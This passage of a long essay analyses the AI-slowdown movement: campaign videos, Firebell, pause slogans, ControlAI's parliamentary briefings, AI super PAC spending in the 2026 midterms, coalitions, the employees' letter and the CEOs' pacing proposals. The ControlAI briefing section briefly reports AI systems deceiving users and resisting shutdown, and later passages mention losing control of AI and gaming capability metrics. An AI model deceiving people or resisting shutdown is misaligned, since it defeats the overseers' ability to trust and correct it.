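Safety organisations also pay for online video. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity where Wiblin works, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first film, released in July 2025, dramatised a scenario in which companies lose control of superintelligence, and attracted millions of views. ControlAI has sponsored established YouTube creators, whose viewers can use ControlAI's website to contact their representatives.

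View counts are hard to interpret. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared channels by minutes watched per dollar spent. They adjusted the totals using their own judgement of the quality of the audience and the message. This is better than counting clicks, but it measures exposure to an argument and is weak evidence of what viewers did next.

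The value of a campaign video depends on what viewers do after watching it, as a calculation with invented rates illustrates. Suppose a video costs $100,000 and gets a million views. If one viewer in 1,000 writes to a legislator, the campaign pays $100 for each letter. If one in 10,000 joins a local group and stays, it pays $1,000 for each member. If half of those people would have acted anyway, the cost of each additional letter or member doubles. A sponsor could measure how many viewers join and stay by giving each video its own sign-up link and checking months later who is still active. A video with a tenth as many views could easily be the better investment if its viewers are much more likely to act.

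### Firebell

Grace designed Firebell almost entirely around spreading the message. Members would join by endorsing a statement, still unwritten in November 2026, that AI is a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. Their main task would be to "make noise", which includes finding more members. Grace compared the group to a giant human fire alarm.

The memo suggests talking to politicians and to relatives at Thanksgiving, and posting on social media. Some members might ring bells across a city at 8pm every night, or outside AI companies when they take a dangerous step, and others might wear bell earrings. A private forum would let members help one another and vote on new ideas, and a leaderboard might show who had recruited the most people.

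Several of these ideas address the problem of silence. Neighbours who hear a bell every evening learn that somebody nearby is worried, and they may hear several bells before they decide to join. The single statement makes the membership figure easier to interpret than PauseAI's, since every member would have endorsed the same claim about danger. Grace expects a simple statement to limit message drift and make any drift easier to police.

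Like PauseAI's network of organisers, Firebell can keep growing only if the average member recruits more than one other person. If 100 founders recruit 80 people, who recruit 64, and so on, membership will level off at 500. A leaderboard might raise the recruitment rate, but it would also reward members for signing up friends who don't intend to ring a bell.

A group whose members mainly recruit more members can also become large without affecting AI. Firebell presumably relies on the noise itself to change what politicians and companies think they can get away with. Recording how many members contacted a legislator would still help, because membership figures don't show this. Grace was still collecting feedback and asking who would join, so there are no results yet. The memo's basic plan asks members to endorse a warning rather than a policy, which avoids arguments about what to demand but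 gives a sympathetic politician nothing specific to vote for.

### The trouble with a short demand

The slogan "Pause AI" fits on a placard, but it leaves out who should pause, which systems they should stop building and what would allow them to start again. Yudkowsky and Soares's full claim concerns superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", but the title of their book omits that condition. A reader who sees only the cover could reasonably conclude that they think nobody could ever build superintelligence safely.

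Some people who share the fear of extinction think this vagueness is a serious mistake. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that advocates should ask for a pause with clear conditions for starting and ending it. RSPs, or responsible scaling policies, are companies' commitments to stop at specified levels of capability unless they have adequate safeguards. Hubinger thought companies and governments would accept such a rule more readily than an immediate halt. He worked at Anthropic, which had just adopted an RSP, so he both knew the approach and had an interest in it.

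The forum writer who worried about suspicion of insiders also thought campaigners were too vague about when development could resume. They say "shut it all down" and also that it would be a tragedy if humanity never built advanced AI, but they rarely say what would justify building it. The writer thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a comparable mistake years earlier, when it said that one careful project should lead the field but didn't say how to identify it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could then each believe it was the careful one. As an illustration, the writer suggested that campaigners might propose letting a randomly chosen committee of safety researchers decide when to resume. Development would restart only if enough of them thought success likely, though a government would probably want some say.

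Yudkowsky objected to pause messaging for nearly the opposite reason. He declined to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was too little and the letter understated the danger. A modest demand may attract more signatures, but it can also make the danger seem small. If companies had paused for six months and then resumed, the public might have thought the matter settled.

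Defenders of an unconditional demand also argue on practical grounds that conditions give companies something to negotiate over, and that a company that writes its own conditions can later rewrite them. Campaigners who demand a halt may also end up with a conditional pause as the compromise, while those who begin with conditions may get only a reporting requirement. Demanding a halt is a plausible bargaining tactic, but it works only if someone on the campaigners' side has worked out acceptable conditions before bargaining starts.

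The Statement on Superintelligence shows that a short demand can include conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute published the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom said that superhuman AI should not go ahead until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never go ahead. "Not until it's safe" is short enough for a placard and probably closer to most people's views than "pause" or "never".

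Under that version, scientists and politicians would have to argue over what counts as consensus, and companies would certainly try to influence the answer. But new supporters would know from the beginning that the halt could end. If a movement recruits people who think they are joining a permanent fight against AI, its own members may refuse the conditions when a government finally offers them.

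## Lobbying and elections

Campaigners who want a law to slow AI can persuade current legislators or help elect different ones. ControlAI concentrates on persuasion, and its small staff has briefed hundreds of lawmakers. Election campaigning costs far more, and most AI-related spending in the 2026 US midterms was about how to regulate AI companies, not whether to slow them down.

### How ControlAI approaches a legislator

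ControlAI began its British campaign in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to MPs and members of the House of Lords to ask for meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes holding more than 150 meetings for ControlAI by February 2026. Of these, 140 were first meetings, and the politician attended 126 of those rather than only sending an assistant.

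Two ControlAI staff usually give the briefing. Parliamentarians are often surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what a single legislator could do about any of this. García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier.

The first step is to support a public statement. It cites experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Several MPs and their staff predicted, when ControlAI showed them the statement, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed.

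After that, ControlAI asks supporters to do more. They introduce colleagues, question ministers, speak in debates and put forward amendments that ControlAI helps to draft. Emails that the public sends through ControlAI's website have brought in few signatures directly. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, which produced an estimated five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas about half of the meetings with unconvinced politicians produced a signature. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

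### How many have signed

In about May 2025, 31 of the 70 legislators ControlAI had met were public supporters. The British total passed 100 that December and reached 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 in the Commons or the Lords and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. They include Viscount Camrose, who as a former minister for AI is the kind of supporter most useful to ControlAI.

The work abroad started later. The figures below are lgonza's, from May 2026.

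| Country | Staff | Lawmakers reached | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatures, debates and draft legislation |
| Canada | 1 | 100 in about nine months | Parliamentary hearings |
| United States | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | Too early to judge |

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI's leaders testified at the Canadian hearings.

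García Martínez thinks support is spreading "faster and faster". Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, but the totals suggest growth has since slowed. ControlAI gained about ten British supporters a month between May and December 2025, but only about five a month over the next five. The most receptive politicians may have signed first, or staff may have moved on to drafting laws. García Martínez also thinks outside events, particularly the spread of sexualised deepfakes, made some parliamentarians more interested.

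PauseAI also lobbies, and reports briefing more than 40 members of the German Bundestag. At its February 2026 conference at the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support. Outsiders can less easily tell what a briefing achieved when no signed statement follows.

### Did the legislators already agree?

ControlAI's conversion rate of about 48.5% sensibly excludes politicians who supported the cause before the meeting or signed without one. The rate suggests the briefings changed what many politicians were willing to say in public. But at that rate, 160 meetings would produce only about 78 supporters, so more than a third of the 125 supporters probably already agreed or signed by another route, such as an email or a colleague's introduction.

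It's also impossible to tell from the rate how many of the others would have signed anyway. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could measure the effect of a briefing by randomly choosing which willing politicians to meet first, then comparing their public statements with those of the politicians still waiting.

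Signing is also a fairly modest commitment. The statement asks the government to keep a promise it has already made, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing the party leadership. The statement does not mention a pause or a ban. ControlAI argues for a ban later, once a supporter knows the subject better.

lgonza and a co-author nevertheless rated the statement a "high" commitment when they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. Both belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they say so. The raw numbers are still impressive. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI gained about 94 a year on a subject few of them knew.

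But Zero Hour's 246 supporters have not got its bill passed, so even twice as many signatures may not be enough. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, did win a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and the backing of a large coalition.

### Speeches, bills and no law

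In December 2025 several British MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the danger, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. In December the government held that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The power would not slow AI in ordinary times, but a government that wanted to enforce a pause would need something like it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

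Sobel then introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that goes much further. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work leading towards it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that private members' bills like this one rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. They can still publicise an idea and give a future government a text to work from. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a push with ControlAI for AI to be formally recognised as such a threat.

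The closest American equivalent is a bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). President Trump could veto it. ControlAI had said it was working with legislators abroad on similar bans, but that does not show that its briefings led to this bill.

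So far, lobbying has produced speeches, hearings and draft laws, but no binding limit on AI development. One reason may be that ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while companies meet ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but about one with ControlAI. The gap is similar in Washington. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, though many of them work on tax, competition and other matters. ControlAI has the equivalent of 1.2 people in Washington.

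### How super PACs work

An American donor may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, but may give any amount to a super PAC, which buys its own advertisements for or against candidates. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. They have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

The AI committees copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake built a huge reserve, attacked a few opponents of the industry and supported likely allies in both parties. After it spent heavily on the 2024 elections, Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) recounts. This encouraged AI investors, although Congress might have passed the law anyway.

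The threat of campaign spending can matter more than the advertisements it buys. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she explains that the political committees mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If a legislator drops a strict bill for fear of a $10 million advertising campaign against them, the industry gets what it wants without spending the money.

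### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the industry's largest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

Public First wants stronger safeguards and is friendlier to state laws. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Public First Action does not publish a list of donors, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI and Google.

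Both networks have mixed positions on regulation. Both want to protect children online, and Carson would accept a federal law overriding state laws if it were comprehensive enough. Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, in the form that Governor Kathy Hochul signed after getting legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties.

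A group can want AI safeguards without wanting slower development. A company can publish a safety plan, report accidents and protect children while training larger models as fast as before. Rules requiring these measures slow AI development only if complying takes time, or if a developer has to wait until its system passes a test. Anthropic is racing to build advanced AI, so its support for Public First is weak evidence that Public First's victories would slow AI development. Public First could still help by getting people who take the risks seriously elected to Congress.

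### What each side spent

Public First's side spent more on candidates, although Leading the Future announced more money. Axios reported Leading the Future's fundraising total in April (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026) and Public First Action's in June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Fortune (2026) compared the two sides' spending in June. Rouhandeh (2026) gave a later total for the industry's side in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

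| | Lighter regulation | Stronger safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by the largest network | More than $140 million by April | More than $80 million by June | Axios; Axios |
| Spent by late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million | Fortune |
| Spent by October | More than $29 million | $48 million | Rouhandeh; Curi |

The October figures come from different counts, and Curi's includes individual donors. They add up to about $77 million, close to the $79 million that White's tracker recorded for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported the $79 million total and said that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, which it can use in 2028.

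These totals leave out most spending on state elections, lobbying and advertisements about AI policy. Leading the Future's network also paid for a committee supporting a candidate for governor of Florida. The industry's total political spending is therefore larger than the table shows. Its advantage in lobbyists also doesn't depend on winning elections.

### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks spent the most against each other in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act and wanted a stronger version than the one Hochul signed. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, this race accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

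Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent advocate of regulation, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores does not, according to an article republished by Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. The commentator Dean Ball thought it would not have been crazy for Leading the Future to support Bores. Someone who mainly wanted to slow the expansion of computing power might also have preferred Lasher, even though safety donors spent $15 million supporting Bores.

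Although Bores lost, Public First's spending on his race may have reassured other legislators. They now know that if the industry attacks them for writing a strict AI law, somebody may spend twice as much defending them, but also that they could still lose.

### The November results

AI and cryptocurrency committees mostly spent on races for safe seats, which their candidates won. But they lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared result, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The table below covers five races with AI money. The figures for South Carolina are from Stan, and the others are from White.

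| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, then $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
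| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It has a good case in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the industry's support with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Voters also voted against AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night. But four of the five Republicans in the table lost, including one Public First had supported.

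The Democrats' very good election explains much of this pattern. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, called it a "sweeping win". Democrats won Senate races even in Kansas and Texas, where AI committees had spent little or nothing. A Republican who lost in South Carolina might have lost without any help from the AI industry, and Evans might have lost in Colorado without Public First's attacks.

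### What a win or a loss can show

Both networks' primary records are weak evidence that their advertisements worked, because many of the candidates they backed were strong favourites. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. If 26 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without the advertisements, about 25 would be expected to win anyway.

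White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It makes a committee look powerful, and the winners may feel grateful. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He took this as a sign that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future may also have preferred spending a little on goodwill from future members of Congress to spending a lot on races its candidates could lose.

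Losses are misleading for the opposite reason. Committees give the most help to allies in danger, so the candidates who receive the most may often lose even if the money helps them. Cryptocurrency committees spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and Brown won. The money did not guarantee his defeat, but it may have reduced his margin.

A better test would compare candidates who received money with similar ones who did not. Suppose Republican Senate candidates did six points worse than expected on average, and Graham did nine points worse. The extra three points would suggest that the money did not help or even hurt him, though his own weaknesses could also explain them. With dozens of comparable races, analysts could start to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

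Even with good evidence that the money worked, we would learn little about voters' views on AI, because the advertisements often avoid the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination, which gave the industry a friendly candidate but no mandate for light regulation. Safety committees that win with advertisements about other issues have the same problem, because their candidates owe them something but have no reason to think voters will punish them for dropping the issue of AI.

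For people who want slower AI, the November results will matter less than whether legislators sponsor strict bills in 2027. Fewer will do so if the industry's threats work, even where its candidates lost, but more will if they have concluded that AI money is more of an embarrassment than a danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

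### The plan for the 2028 primaries

Humans in Control wants to influence presidential candidates without spending as much as a super PAC. In the 2028 primaries, its volunteers will attend campaign events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. Candidates are still working out their positions at that stage, and in the states that vote early they answer questions from small audiences. Humans in Control cares more about this race than about any one seat in Congress because a president can direct federal agencies and negotiate with other countries.

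The plan could work with few people. If a candidate holds 20 public events in a state, 15 volunteers attending four each can put three people at every event. The candidate will need a prepared answer, and journalists may start asking the same question. Because the volunteers question every serious candidate, they also avoid having to guess the winner, which Public First had to do in New York.

Humans in Control gives several reasons why this might fail. In-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in 2028, which is partly why the group also runs a remote programme. People worried about jobs or child safety may not organise around losing control of AI. Volunteers may also ask for policies that do nothing about the worst dangers, which the group hopes to prevent with training and clear core messages.

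Humans in Control may fail to earn trust in both parties. It reports that "commonsense rules" and protecting families appeal across party lines, but admits that its team needs more political diversity. The politics or the technology could also change. The group acknowledges that grassroots pressure alone cannot produce an international agreement, which would require diplomats, policy experts and ways to verify compliance.

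A candidate can also give a reassuring answer that commits them to very little. "I'll make sure AI is safe" would satisfy many audiences and fit either super PAC network's programme. Volunteers would learn more by asking whether the candidate would stop companies from building an AI system that nobody has shown they can control, and what the candidate would do about it in the first hundred days. Supporters could then hold the winner to a clear answer in 2029.

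## Alliances with other movements and with people inside AI companies

In March 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest federation of US unions, backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which would prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. In its own attached statement, the institute asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, worker training and a voice for workers in AI research, but did not mention superintelligence.

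In most alliances, the ally brings members, money or standing that campaigners for slower AI lack, and wants help with its own problem in return. People inside AI companies can bring technical authority, and those who run a company can also slow its AI development themselves. In return, insiders usually want development to continue in some form.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration. Its supporters wrote the text in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the organisations behind it. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it, and so did Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a former Democratic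 national security adviser. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed.

The clause on superintelligence repeats the conditional prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Two other clauses could slow the most advanced work. One rules out systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and the other requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. Most of the remaining 30 principles concern matters such as children's chatbots, labelling, personal data and legal liability, and would do little to slow development.

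The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits signatories to very little, because they agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. A teachers' union that signed because of child safety, for example, has not promised to lobby against superintelligence. But campaigners can point to its signature when they ask it to support a specific bill.

In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as wanted children protected from manipulative AI (73%) or companies held legally responsible for harm (72%). However, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 survey in which existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Campaigners seem to need allies more to bring in people who care enough to act than to increase agreement.

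The same text can also support very different messages. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, stressed AI's "incredible opportunities". In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign group Ekō asked the public to sign, arguing that billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman were treating the world as a laboratory. The institute launched its own advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, more than 13 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

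### What each ally might settle for

The table below lists the main kinds of outside ally. The last column contains plausible concessions, not offers that anyone has made.

| Ally | What it brings | What it wants | What might satisfy it without slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Members and contacts with legislators | Bargaining power over AI at work | Contracts that limit layoffs |
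| Churches | Regular meetings and standing with conservatives | Protection of family and community life | Limits on AI companions |
| Parents' groups | Public sympathy | Safety for children | Age checks and chatbot testing |
| Artists | Well-known names | Control over their work | Licensing fees |
| Opponents of data centres | Local organisation | Lower bills, clean water and a say in planning | Building somewhere else |

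Opponents of data centres are unusual because they could slow AI without caring about superintelligence. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, which is harder to get when a town refuses a data centre. But the company may build in another town, or in a country with weaker oversight. A general shortage of computing power would also affect hospitals and schools that use AI, and the largest developers could outbid them for what remained.

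Unions have the most members to offer, but they disagree among themselves. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders are embracing AI and that rank-and-file workers are pushing back. When leaders of many of the biggest unions met Senator Bernie Sanders in April, they attacked "AI oligarchs" but asked for a fair rollout with workers in charge, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The union UE takes a similar position in *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit*. It compares AI to the tractor and the cash machine, which also replaced workers, and sees "immense potential" for AI to reduce workloads.

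By September, Sanders had gone further and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Unions might follow, but most of their demands concern who benefits from AI. Campaigners' best argument to unions is probably that a slower pace would give them longer to negotiate.

### The coalition and the walkout

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is separate from the declaration, although the Future of Life Institute helped to start both. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the coalition on 15 September, with members from technology, investment, philanthropy and research as well as activism. Its five programmes are coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, bringing together countries other than the US and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better AI products.

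None of these is a slowdown, and two of them involve building or selling AI. That makes it easier for investors and technologists to join the coalition, but harder for the coalition to support a halt. People who want a treaty may find the coalition's work with other countries most useful, because governments have to propose and negotiate treaties.

The walkout on 20 October had a much blunter demand. Four days beforehand, Irreplaceable listed 22 partner organisations. At least three work mainly on AI: Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable. The others included the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. None was recognisably conservative, so the alliance was politically much narrower than the one behind the declaration. That could make it harder for Humans in Control to earn trust in both parties.

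The partners agreed on the word "freeze", but less clearly on its meaning. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable objects to AI's effects on careers, neighbourhoods, privacy and the climate, and warns that AI could kill everyone. But its home page defines a slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks, which would leave most AI alone. Before the event, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the aim as a national freeze with more public oversight. KQED reported that one sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and that an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke to the crowd. Stop the AI Race wants a pause agreed by all the major companies.

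The San Francisco crowd of about two dozen people barely outnumbered the partner organisations. The 50 cities and campuses are a better sign of the alliance's reach, and San Francisco may have been one of the weaker sites. Four days before the walkout, 19 of the 22 locations on Irreplaceable's page were campuses, where students can leave class together more easily than employees can leave work. Still, an organisation may endorse the walkout without bringing many of its members. Irreplaceable could find out how many people each partner brings by asking it to recruit for particular sites and counting who came.

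A broad demand can also put people off. In July, a march in the same city by Stop the AI Race drew a crowd in the low hundreds. Its organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the precision of this demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general. The July march was on a Saturday and the walkout on a Tuesday, so the difference in turnout does not prove that precise demands attract more people.

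### Everyone's grievances, or one?

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety cannot match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. Transformer reports that he calls job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a small set of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account, and he thinks people worried about extinction are describing the same problem from another angle.

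John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about the risk of extinction but would raise it through "side roads". He wants campaigners to approach anyone worried about their children or a data centre near their home. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make online videos about AI safety, says the field has left out many of the people AI affects most. Organisers on the left often put the people most affected by an issue at the centre of a campaign because they will fight hardest.

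Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a movement that takes on every complaint about AI will end up dropping the risk of extinction from its agenda. Data centre moratoriums and child safety laws attract crowds but may do little about the gravest risks. He thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague support of most of the public, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and that whoever has organised voters will shape it.

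McCoy may be right about that and still not get a slowdown. Suppose an alliance backs a bill that protects workers, children, artists and local communities and also bans superintelligence. If the industry accepts everything except the ban, most of the allies have reason to take the deal. Campaigners would need their allies to agree beforehand not to drop the ban, and it is unclear what campaigners could offer a union in return. A shared diagnosis doesn't solve this either, because a government that took control of AI from billionaires might decide to build superintelligence even faster, to stay ahead of China.

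A deeper objection is that many of the arguments that win support for slowing AI would apply to a vast range of technologies. An admirer of Grace's 2022 essay made this point after slowing AI had become a common goal. New machines often put people out of work, and the printing press helped to spread misinformation. Anyone who accepts those as sufficient reasons to stop AI ought to oppose much of the technological progress that has made people richer and healthier. The same writer thought allying with people who hold these views was probably still a good idea, but found it hard to do so without starting to adopt their beliefs.

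This is a strong reason for campaigners to be careful about what they say, but a weaker reason to avoid alliances. UE wants to share the benefits of AI, and the Pro-Human declaration describes a future of "unprecedented health and prosperity". Campaigners can support a union's demand for consultation over layoffs without saying that AI must never replace a job. PauseAI plans to work with unions, parents, health workers and artists while still asking for its own remedy, a pause on the most dangerous systems until independent evaluators are satisfied they are safe. Keeping to that remedy also limits message drift, but only if PauseAI's new members accept it too.

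### The employees' letter

Some company employees share the concerns of outside allies. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice want Amazon to stop powering AI with dirty energy, and they fear the power that a few companies and an increasingly authoritarian government could gain. Amazon could meet their demand on energy and still keep expanding AI.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a letter about the pace of AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

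*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too quickly for people to understand or control. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement therefore asks the US government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

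A government could do everything the AI company employees' open letter asks without slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as a request to prepare for future coordination, and would have gone further. Much of the public heard that the letter called for a slowdown, for example from ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

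The letter may still help bring about a pause. A treaty would need ways to measure AI development and check that rivals are complying, and the signatories asked for work on these to begin. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each company now knows that senior people at its rivals are worried, and knows that its rivals know this too. This could matter a great deal in Grace's game, where restraint is the best choice only if the other player also holds back.

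Campaigners quickly put the letter to use. One drafted an email that Americans could send to Congress in support of it, and told them not to worry much about the exact policy, because a staff member would probably just record one more constituent in favour of regulating AI. That may be true of a single email, but the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down will matter once legislators start drafting a bill.

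### What the chief executives proposed

Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling on companies to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed the call.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what a law should contain. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess its risks, let outsiders test it and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

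The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly AI is advancing. If a company takes six months to develop each generation, a mandatory 75-day wait would reduce its pace by about 30%. If automated research cut the development time to one month, the same wait would reduce the pace by about 70%. These are upper estimates, because researchers could keep working during the wait with the help of an older model.

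Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

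They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice between ten equally likely words. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

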